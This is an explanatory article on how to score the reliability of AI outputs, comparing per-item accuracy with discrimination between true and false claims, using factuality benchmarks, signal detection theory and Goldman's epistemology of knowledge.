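# Measuring the Reliability of AI Outputs: Accuracy on Single Answers and Discrimination Across a Class of Claims

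## What is being scored: answers, claims and classes of claims

An AI system's outputs are reliable to the extent that people can count on them being true. Reliability matters most for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which answer questions, summarise documents and check facts, and can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. Researchers can measure reliability by counting a system's correct answers or by testing how well the system separates true statements from false ones in a defined collection. These methods can rank two systems in opposite orders.

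In a hypothetical test, two systems must label each of 100 statements true or false, and 90 of the statements are true. System A calls every statement true and is right 90 times. System B accepts 72 of the 90 true statements and rejects 8 of the 10 false ones, so it is right 80 times. Both systems then label a new set of 50 true and 50 false statements. A again calls every statement true and is right 50 times. If B accepts true statements and rejects false ones at the same rates as before, it gets 40 of each right, and its accuracy stays at 80%.

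| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share right, 90 true and 10 false | 90% | 80% |
| Share right, 50 true and 50 false | 50% | 80% |
| Share of true statements accepted | 100% | 80% |
| Share of false statements accepted | 100% | 20% |

A *claim* is a statement that is true or false. A tester may give the system a claim to judge, as here, or the system may make one in an answer. For example, a model that replies "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital has claimed that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A *class of claims* is the defined set that the tester calculates a score over and intends the score to apply to. Choosing the class is itself a hard problem. The *base rate* is the share of claims in the class that are true, 90% in the first set above and 50% in the second. *Per-item accuracy* is the share of answers that are right when each is marked on its own. For System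 A it always equals the base rate, because A is right exactly when the claim is true.

The bottom two rows of the table are the *hit rate*, the share of true claims that the system accepts as true, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of false claims that it accepts as true. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe perceptual decisions under uncertainty. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to people judging true and false statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. Someone who believes a false statement has produced a false alarm, but people do this for different reasons. Some cannot tell true statements from false ones, and they also reject many true ones. Others tend to call everything true, so their hit rate is high too. System A is the extreme case of this tendency. Training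 people to recognize false statements will probably do little for those who accept too many statements in general.

A system often gives a claim a score and accepts the claim if the score is above a *threshold*. If a tester lowers the threshold, the system accepts more claims of both sorts, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise. A behaves like a system whose threshold is below every score it gives. Signal detection theory calls the threshold the criterion, and Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, explains why the theory separates it from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two sorts of case apart. In perception experiments, changing the rewards for right and wrong verdicts moves the criterion without changing sensitivity, while a fainter stimulus lowers sensitivity without moving the criterion.

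Language models do show this kind of lean. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a test on 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in which models had to answer TRUE or FALSE in several languages. Each claim's score was how much more strongly the model favoured TRUE than FALSE when it had to answer. Several models leaned heavily towards one verdict in some languages, which lowered their accuracy for a reason unrelated to their ability to separate true claims from false ones. The researchers therefore compared languages by how well the scores ranked true claims above false ones, which does not depend on where the threshold is set.

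*Discrimination* is how well a system's verdicts or scores separate true claims from false ones. For plain verdicts, the simplest measure is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In both classes, this is 0 for System A, which treats true and false claims exactly alike, and 60 percentage points for System B. *Euston* (2026), a paper on training a model to stop going along with false mathematical statements, calls this quantity the "discrimination gap" and calculates it from rejections, as the share of false statements that the model calls false minus the share of true statements that it calls false. If a model rejected ten percentage points more of each, its gap would not change. For scores, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one.

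The same problem arises in forecasting rain. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, publishes a guide to checking forecasts. Its example is an invented year with 105 wet days and 260 dry ones. The forecaster predicts rain on 82 of the wet days and 38 of the dry ones, for an accuracy of 83%. A forecaster who never predicted rain would have reached 71% in the same year. The guide warns that the most common category heavily influences accuracy. Its separation score is again the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.63 for the forecaster in the example and 0 for the one who never predicts rain.

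The false-alarm *rate* and the false-alarm *ratio* are easy to confuse. In the same example, the false-alarm rate is 15%, which is the 38 mistaken forecasts of rain divided by all 260 dry days. The false-alarm ratio is 32%, which is the same 38 forecasts divided by the 120 days on which the forecaster predicted rain.

### Judging claims and rating one's own answers

Researchers test discrimination in two ways. In a Type 1 test, the tester presents claims and the system judges them. In a Type 2 test, the system answers questions, the tester marks the answers, and the score reflects whether the system was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

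Systems A and B took a Type 1 test. *SWORD* (2026) describes a large one, with statements built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some statements are unaltered and count as true, while the rest are distorted in one of four ways and count as false. The test has 2,500 statements in each of eight languages, and models must say whether each is true or false. If the five kinds of statement are equally common, a model that always answered "false" would be right 80% of the time, using the reverse of System A's strategy. *SWORD* avoids this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each kind. Accuracy on the undistorted statements is the hit rate. Accuracy on the distorted ones, leaving aside "unsure" answers, is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

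The Type 2 design comes from research on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two types of judgement. Type 1 judgements are about states of the world, such as whether a light flashed, and Type 2 judgements are about the person's own responses. In Type 2, a hit is high confidence in a right answer, and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. The two abilities are connected, because someone who guesses at random in a two-choice task will be right half the time, but only by chance, so self-knowledge can't identify which answers are right.

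*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the design to language models and gives an imaginary case that is useful to compare with System A. One model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Another is right only 80% of the time, but it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A user can decide which of the second model's answers to trust by looking at its confidence, but can't do this with the first model because its confidence never changes.

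The designs therefore suit different uses. A newspaper that wants software to screen politicians' statements needs to know whether the software can tell true claims from false ones made by other people, which is a Type 1 question. Someone who asks a chatbot questions and has time to check a few of the replies needs to know whether the chatbot's confidence helps identify the ones worth checking. That is a Type 2 question. The procedure can look almost the same in both cases. One common technique, P(True), takes the probability that a model gives to the word "true" when it has to say whether a statement or answer is correct. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) includes P(True) in a comparison on ready-made statements, whereas *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) has models apply it to their own answers.

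The two types of test also differ in how the base rate is set. In a Type 1 test, the tester sets it, so every system faces the same mixture. In a Type 2 test, it is the share of the system's own answers that are right, so it varies between systems. When Cacioli gave four small models the same 5,000 trivia questions, the share of right answers ranged from 48% to 63%, so the models' confidence scores were tested on different mixtures of right and wrong answers.

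Accuracy and Type 2 discrimination also come from separate steps, so a tester can change one without changing the other. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* varied the language in which a model checked its answer. This can change how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can't change accuracy, because the model has already answered. The ten models were least accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but their ratings of their own answers discriminated best there.

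Both figures depend on accurate marking. A claim in a Type 1 test has its truth value from the start, but a free answer has to be marked right or wrong, often by software. In the same study, accuracy on one multiple-choice set was 52% when answers had to match exactly and 66% when a judge marked them. Cacioli had to correct his results after finding that his automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize right answers inside longer sentences. The corrections changed the models' ranking by accuracy and, since a Type 2 test uses the same marks, their ranking by how informative their confidence was.

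Some papers use "Type 1" more loosely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, uses it for answering any question and "Type 2" for monitoring that answer. Accuracy on a quiz then counts as a Type 1 result, which can cause confusion because a quiz with open questions never gives the model a false claim to reject. This difference also affects the mathematics. An earlier version of Cacioli's study used a measure that compares Type 2 performance with a Type 1 choice between two alternatives, but he dropped it because open questions offer no such choice.

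### "Reliability" and "discrimination" in other fields

In the theory of educational and psychological testing, reliability means consistency. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes it as the extent to which scores stay the same over replications of a measurement procedure. No single definition of a replication is correct, it adds; the investigator decides whether it means new questions, new examiners or another day. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, applies this sense to AI, with the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because its readings are consistent, even though they are all wrong. System A, which never varies its verdict, would be perfectly reliable by this standard. In this literature, the word usually describes the test rather than the system that takes it. A benchmark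 (a standard set of test questions) is unreliable if running it again the next day ranks the same models in a different order.

Forecasters mean something else by reliability. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines it as the average agreement between forecast values and observed values. If a forecast is reliable in this sense, rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Most work on AI calls this calibration. Confusingly, psychologists use the word in yet another sense. Fleming and Lau list both "reliability" and "discrimination" among the names for Type 2 sensitivity.

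Engineers use "reliability" most broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divided reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They apply these to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. They keep all four separate from accuracy because an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Discrimination is one of their measures of predictability. The debate over AI outputs uses "reliability" in its everyday sense of how far people can count on the outputs being true, which doesn't specify how to score it.

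In test theory, "discrimination" also describes a question, and means how well the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. A claim that every system judges correctly doesn't separate the systems, so it has no discrimination in this sense, even though each system may be excellent at telling true claims from false ones. When the word describes a system, it has the signal-detection meaning.

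### The dispute

People who ask how reliable a system is usually want one number, but they disagree about which one. Some would use per-item accuracy over the answers the system gives, which makes System A more reliable than System B in the first class and less reliable in the second. Others would use discrimination across a class of claims, which puts B ahead in both. Still others would have the system state a probability for each claim, then score the probabilities by their calibration or by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Systems A and B cannot yet be scored this way because neither has stated a probability. Some studies report more than one kind of measure. *Truth in Contrast*, for example, reports calibration, AUROC and the Brier score for 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages.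 Readers still have to decide which one to use when the measures conflict.

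## The case for scoring individual answers

People rely on AI outputs one at a time. Someone who asks a chatbot for the source of a quotation needs that answer to be right, and if it is wrong, the system's skill at sorting other claims doesn't help. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, users tend to miss confident wrong answers, and they check less as they come to trust a tool more. Per-item accuracy counts errors like those in one of the article's examples, a book about AI and truth in which the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations.

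Anyone who disputes a mark can also look up the question, the reply and the reference answer, and mark the reply again. For one set of factual questions in Google's FACTS benchmarks, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) had three annotators independently verify each question and answer, and dropped any answer that no Wikipedia page supported. A discrimination score gives people less to inspect because it describes a whole class of claims rather than a single answer.

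Counting right answers requires nothing from the system except its replies, whereas a Type 2 test also needs its confidence in each one.

System A's strategy of calling everything true also mostly fails on open questions, because the same reply can't correctly answer a question about a birthplace and one about a boiling point. Cheng and colleagues left yes/no questions out of the same set because a model could guess the answers.

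### How factual benchmarks mark an answer

Several current benchmarks are modeled on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the set and explains that the questions are short because long replies often contain dozens of claims, which are hard to check. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after removing near-duplicates and correcting or dropping faulty reference answers.

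In SimpleQA Verified, a second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a reply that gives Malia and Sasha with a caveat about needing to double-check is marked correct, because it commits to the right answer. "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a reply that gives Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other name counts as not attempted. So does a reply that lists several possible pairs without choosing one, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. A reply that settles on a wrong name is marked incorrect even if it is hedged.

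FACTS tests models in four ways: recalling facts from memory (Parametric), answering with access to a web search tool (Search), answering questions about images (Multimodal), and writing long answers based on a supplied document (Grounding). The headline score is the average of the four accuracies. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the December 2025 results, at 68.8%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Its grading adds a fourth mark, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, if the reference answer for the heating value of a fuel is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

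These benchmarks turn the same marks into scores in different ways. Suppose two systems, C and D, each get 100 questions. C answers all of them, 60 right and 40 wrong. D gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 45. In the table, *c* is the number of right answers, *i* the number of wrong ones, *a* the number of abstentions and *n* the total number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | Where it is the headline score | C | D |
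|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / n | FACTS | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + i) | None of the three | 60% | 91% |
| F1 | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | SimpleQA Verified | 60% | 65% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / n | AA-Omniscience | 20 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | i / (n − c) | None of the three | 100% | 10% |

AA-Omniscience includes partially correct answers in *n* but gives them no points.

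Accuracy when attempted is easy to inflate, since a model that answered only one question, and got it right, would score 100%. F1, the harmonic mean of the first two measures, gives a little credit for abstaining, because an abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer. A guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues with an F1 of 55.6%, so any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

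F1 can also hide large differences in how often a model gives wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly equal F1 scores, at 28.3% and 28.2%. But Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and got 16% of the full set wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 69% of the full set wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, its own run of the benchmark, Epoch AI describes abstaining as preferable to answering wrongly, but reports only accuracy, which it considers easier to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the higher accuracy, 27.8% to Opus 4's 19.2%, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

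The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an abstention. The rate means little without the model's accuracy. In one set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If D learned to answer 20 of the questions it now abstains on, its 5 errors would be divided by 30 instead of 50, and its rate would rise from 10% to 17%.

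### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Accuracy gives an abstention the same mark as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. A model that abstains when it is unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making confident guesses because developers optimise them to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

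They doubt that more hallucination tests would help, because the mainstream benchmarks would still penalise honest uncertainty and developers would still pay attention to them. Their remedy is to change the marking in the mainstream benchmarks and to tell the model about it. The instructions for each question would state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer would earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t). If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

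q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A model should therefore answer when it is more confident than the target and abstain when it is less confident. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and a target of 90% gives 9. With a target of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy. Some human exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

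The net score in AA-Omniscience has the same penalty as a target of 50%, and gives D 45 and C 20. At a target of 75%, D scores 50 − 15 = 35 and C scores 60 − 120 = −60. C scores higher than D only when the target is below about 22%, where the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.29 points. A target that low might suit someone who is brainstorming and will check everything later, but not someone who will act on the answer.

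Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would depend on the likely harm from an error, which varies by application and user, and that any target in a general benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary. They want benchmarks to state the target so that a model can adapt to it. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does are each best under some penalty, and neither is best in general. Jackson and colleagues discuss a milder penalty of half a point, which corresponds to a target of one third, partly because a model that refused every question would have scored 0 on their benchmark and ranked fourth among the 36 models in their first results.

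That would no longer happen near the top of the table. The best net score on the original questions was 4.8 in those results. It rose to 13 with Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and later to 43 with Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's 2026 results. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so newer results aren't comparable with these.

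The choice of formula still changes the ranking of current models. In Artificial Analysis' revised benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but comes third on net score with 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. These two models are real counterparts of C and D. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to 0, although a model told about the heavier penalty ought to abstain more often. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

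One general ranking of AI models now gives some credit for abstaining, which is a small step towards the remedy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in the company's general index of model ability. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the share of non-correct responses that avoid a wrong answer makes up another 5%. However, the AA-Omniscience instructions, as Jackson and colleagues published them, specify only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not how much better, so a model can't work out how confident it should be before it answers.

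### What a penalty for wrong answers measures

A penalty for wrong answers already rewards Type 2 discrimination, because a model that chooses which questions to answer is acting on its confidence. Suppose D would have got 60 right and 40 wrong, like C, if it had been forced to answer everything. By abstaining, it kept 50 of the 60 right answers (a Type 2 hit rate of 83%) and only 5 of the 40 wrong ones (a false-alarm rate of 12.5%). If D had chosen its 45 abstentions at random, it could expect 33 right answers and 22 wrong ones, for a net score of 11, which is worse than C's 20. D beats C on net score because it abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

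A supporter of per-item marking can therefore accept most of Kalai and colleagues' objection and keep the method. Each answer still gets its own mark that others can check, and the system still doesn't have to report a confidence score. But the result describes the system's confidence at only one threshold. The marks don't show which of D's 55 answers it was more confident in, so a user who wants only the 20 safest can't tell from the score whether D could pick them out. A system whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well can also lose points by setting its threshold too high or too low. Kalai and colleagues propose testing at several stated confidence targets and comparing accuracy and error rates across them. They want the model to answer when its confidence meets each target and abstain otherwise, which they call "behavioral calibration."

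Their paper also connects wrong answers with Type 1 discrimination, in a theorem about base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet had further training to make them useful assistants. The theorem uses an imaginary test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then gives a minimum for how often the model generates errors:

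error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged in the test) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small in base models. The middle term is often small too. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and only one right one. If birthdays follow no pattern the model could have learned, it will misjudge close to half of the statements about unfamiliar people's birthdays, and nearly all the birthdays it generates for them will be wrong.

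This supports the case for counting errors, since it means that poor discrimination in a base model will show up in its answers. But the theorem sets no upper limit on errors, so a model that judges statements well could still generate many false ones. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the text it learned from, which is why δ appears in the formula.

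### Errors per claim and errors per response

A short question usually produces one claim to mark. A biography or a summary contains many, so the tester must decide whether to count the false claims or the responses that contain at least one. If each response makes 20 claims, and each claim is independently 98% likely to be right, the chance that a response is entirely right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A report on this system could accurately say either that 2% of its claims are wrong or that about a third of its responses contain an error.

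Whether errors occur independently matters a great deal here. In 100 such responses, about 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. If each error is in a different response, only 60 responses are free of error, but if the errors fill two responses from beginning to end, 98 are. Readers therefore can't tell from the error rate per claim how often a whole response is safe to use, even if they know how long the responses are.

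FACTS Grounding scores each response as a whole and passes it only if the supplied document supports every claim that needs support. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues likewise treat a long answer with any falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. This strict rule suits someone who will publish or forward the whole text, but the error rate per claim is closer to the risk for someone who wants one fact from a long reply.

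The strict rule also treats trivial and serious errors alike. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that described a photograph of a mural and included all four facts the annotators had listed as essential. The response failed because it said that the artist's signature was white and inside the mural, when the name was in black text below it. Another response failed because it gave the wrong date for a locomotive, and the date was half of what the user had asked for.

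Both of these counts cover only the claims that the system makes. *Precision*, the share of those claims that are right, doesn't measure what the system left out, so a system can raise its precision by saying less and keeping to safe generalities. In one FACTS example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. The system answers that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document supports all of this, but the answer is useless. FACTS Grounding therefore also marks a response as inaccurate if it doesn't properly address the request.

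FACTS Multimodal requires a response to cover the essential facts and not contradict the reference facts, the image or common knowledge, and it measures the two separately. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of responses without a contradiction, 65.1%, but only 58.8% of its responses covered the essential facts. Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions in 57.3% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 68.4%. Gemini 3 Pro passed both checks in 46.1% of its responses, compared with 41.5% for GPT-5 mini.

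## The case for scoring how well a system tells true from false

Suppose a system is given ten true claims and labels them all true. System A would always do this, because it calls every claim true. System B can tell true from false, but imperfectly, and accepts each true claim with a probability of 80%. If its errors are independent, it would get all ten right only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Someone who knew only this record and had to guess which system produced it should favor A by about nine to one, even though A can't tell true from false.

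Testing both systems on ten false claims would correct the mistake. A accepts all ten, while B rejects about eight and has only about a one in ten million chance of accepting all ten. But on a test with only false claims, a system that rejects everything would get full marks, so a tester needs both true and false claims.

A right verdict is good evidence that a system can judge a claim only if the system would probably have given a different verdict had the claim been false. A tester can sometimes check this directly. If the system says a contract runs until 2030 based on a copy of the contract, the tester can change the date in the copy and ask again. But most claims are about the world, which the tester can't edit, so the tester has to use similar claims that are false. The resulting discrimination score describes how the system handles a class of claims, not how good any single verdict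 is.

This argument matters less for open questions than for requests to judge a claim, as in fact-checking, or for leading questions that contain one.

### Goldman's fake barns

Philosophers have made a similar argument about human knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) imagines a man, Henry, driving through the countryside and pointing out a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn to his son. Henry sees well and identifies everything correctly. He doesn't know that he has just entered a district full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. The barn he pointed out is real, but he would have called a façade a barn too. Goldman expects most people to say that Henry knows he saw a barn, and to take it back when they hear about the façades.

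Henry has the same belief, evidence and eyesight with or without the façades, and he is 100% accurate on the drive either way. Goldman's explanation is that to know something, a person must be able to distinguish the situation in which it is true from relevant situations in which it is false. He calls a mental process reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also produce true beliefs, or at least hold back false ones, in relevant hypothetical situations. Henry could always have been looking at a façade, but the façades nearby make that possibility relevant.

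Goldman's account doesn't require the knower to have reasons, so it is easy to apply to machines. He notes that people are tempted to say an automatic door "knows" someone is coming, and he attributes this to the door's ability to distinguish between something being there and nothing being there. It would be odd to say the door has adequate evidence.

Some mistakes don't matter on this account. Oscar, another of Goldman's characters, sees a dachshund and correctly takes it for a dog, although he would also take a wolf for a dog. Goldman thinks Oscar still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look quite different to him from a dachshund. By the same reasoning, a model that accepts false claims about obscure medieval battles may still judge claims about Australia's capital correctly. To test whether it does, the tester needs false claims that the model could plausibly confuse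 with the true one, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

Goldman also doubts that discrimination is enough if it arises by luck. Suppose Sam can't tell Judy from her identical twin, Trudy. He then hits his head, and the blow makes him look for a mole that Judy, by coincidence, has just developed. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman hesitates to say that he knows which one he is looking at. A language model could get a good discrimination score by a similar accident. If the tester made the false claims by using software to alter true ones from an encyclopedia, the model might only be reacting to awkward wording.

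Goldman doesn't settle which alternatives are relevant. He asks whether it would matter if the only façades were in Sweden, and he leans towards the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't determine the answer. A tester has similar freedom in choosing false claims, so two careful testers could give the same system different scores.

### Claims that could not have been false

Goldman's test depends on what Henry would have believed if he had been looking at a façade. The test doesn't work for a theorem, because there is no situation in which a theorem is false. A system that always affirms that there are infinitely many prime numbers will be right every time it is asked, however badly it reasons.

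Philosophers have run into this problem with a condition called safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its main defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, who hold that someone knows a claim only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, gives the example of Paige, who uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13. The calculator is broken and displays answers at random, but it happens to display 156, which is right. Paige's belief that 12 × 13 = 156 is safe because it could never be false, yet she can't have gained knowledge from a broken calculator.

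Pritchard at first avoided the problem by limiting his theory to claims that could have been false. Hirvelä answers with a case borrowed from Greco, in which Fred, a colour-blind man, looks at a frog and correctly believes that it is green. All the frogs in the area are bound to be green because of how they evolved, so Fred could not easily have been wrong, but he still can't tell green from other colours. Many ordinary facts present a tester with the same difficulty. The boiling point of water won't change between tests, so a system that affirms it every time will always be right.

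Pritchard and Williamson both widened the condition to cover other claims. In Pritchard's later version, a belief is safe only if the person could not easily have reached any false belief on the same basis, even one about something else. Williamson counts only claims close to the original. Paige now fails the condition because the same calculator could easily have displayed 146, and Fred fails because he could easily have taken something red for green.

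To find out whether a system can judge that 12 × 13 = 156, a tester should also present false equations, such as 12 × 13 = 146 and 12 × 14 = 158. A system that affirms them all is agreeing whether or not the equation is true. The "discrimination gap" in *Euston* applies this idea to mathematical statements.

Philosophers still disagree about how far to widen the condition. Hirvelä thinks Pritchard's version fails to exclude some lucky beliefs. For example, Tom picks a thermometer at random from a box and gets the right reading, without realising that all the others are faulty. If his method is "using this thermometer", it could not easily have misled him, but if it is "using a thermometer from this box", it could. Hirvelä would therefore count the other beliefs that Tom could easily have reached in the same inquiry. Bernecker (2020) argues in *Against global method safety* that the widened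 condition is too strict. He points out that some methods can produce only one belief, and that a person who could easily be wrong about a precise claim may still know a looser one. Collin is convinced by Roland and Cogburn's (2011) argument that neither Williamson's version nor Pritchard's succeeds, while Zhao examines which other claims are relevant.

These disputes matter less to a tester than to a theorist of knowledge. A sign that reads "12 × 13 = 156" has only one output, and testing it could not show whether it is reliable, because any reliability it has comes from the person who painted it. Bernecker's point about precision is more useful in practice. A model may be poor at telling the right year from the year before but good at telling the right century from a wrong one, and a single score for both would hide the difference.

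### ChatGPT's verdicts on 719 research hypotheses

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, and marked its verdict right if it matched the article's findings. They repeated the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

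Overall, 76.5% of the verdicts were right in 2024 and 80% in 2025, but on hypotheses that the research had not supported, only 13.6% and 16.4% were right. GPT-5 mini therefore called about 84% of the unsupported hypotheses true.

The paper doesn't report what share of the hypotheses the research supported, or how often ChatGPT was right about those, but the other figures set a minimum for that share. If GPT-5 mini accepted every supported hypothesis, about 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported for it to reach 80% accuracy overall. If it rejected any supported hypotheses, the share must have been higher.

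| Share of hypotheses supported (assumed) | Supported hypotheses called true | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 100% | 16 points |
| 80% | 96% | 12 points |
| 85% | 91% | 8 points |
| 90% | 87% | 3 points |

System A would have scored at least 76% on this set, and it would have beaten GPT-5 mini if more than 80% of the hypotheses were supported. In the most favourable case, GPT-5 mini's discrimination was 16 percentage points, compared with 60 for System B.

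Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for chance and get 60%. A coin toss would be right half the time, so they measure how much of the distance from 50% to 100% the model covered. The same method gives 53% for 2024, although Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, the press release about the study, gives 60% for both years. The paper calls the adjusted figure Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance. But the chance level in kappa depends on how often each label and each verdict occurs. When most hypotheses are supported and the model calls nearly all of them true, labels and verdicts will agree by chance far more than half the time. With the figures in the paper, kappa can't be higher than about 0.23. So even the adjusted figure makes the model look much better at judging hypotheses than it was.

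GPT-5 mini's verdicts also sometimes changed when the researchers repeated a question. It gave the right verdict all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, and Cicek says in the press release that some got five "true" answers and five "false" ones. The researchers advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers. This would expose unstable verdicts but not errors that the model makes every time, and GPT-5 mini was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses.

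ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true" also complicates two of the paper's other conclusions. ChatGPT did best on mediation hypotheses, which propose that one thing affects another through a third, and worst on moderation hypotheses, which propose that an effect depends on some condition. Cicek and colleagues take this as a sign that it struggles with conditional reasoning, but a system that calls nearly everything true will do best on whichever type the research most often supported. They also infer that ChatGPT's reasoning had hardly changed between the two years, because it tended to be right about the same hypotheses in both, but this would also happen with two systems that shared only a tendency to answer "true".

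Some answers may have been marked wrongly because, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, a supported hypothesis may not be true and an unsupported one may not be false. The second problem is probably more serious. A study can fail to find an effect that exists, so some of the "true" verdicts counted as errors may have been right. Both models were also free versions that are now out of date, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

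### Goldman's later definition

Goldman's second account of reliability, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), seems to favour accuracy. Goldman argues that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, and defines reliability as the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning have this tendency, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as producing mostly true beliefs or a high ratio of true to false ones. In the class of 90 true and 10 false claims, System A meets that standard, since 90% of the claims it accepts are true.

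Even there, the definition matches per-item accuracy only if rejecting a claim counts as believing it is false. If only accepted claims count as beliefs, System B does better than System A, because 72 of the 74 claims B accepts (97%) are true.

The earlier account is also about knowledge, while the later one is about justification. Henry's eyesight generally gives him true beliefs, so on the later account he is justified in believing that he sees a barn, even among the façades, but he doesn't know that he sees one. Someone who will always use a system on the same mixture of claims may be satisfied with a high share of true beliefs. But if the mixture could change, a high share in one test isn't enough.

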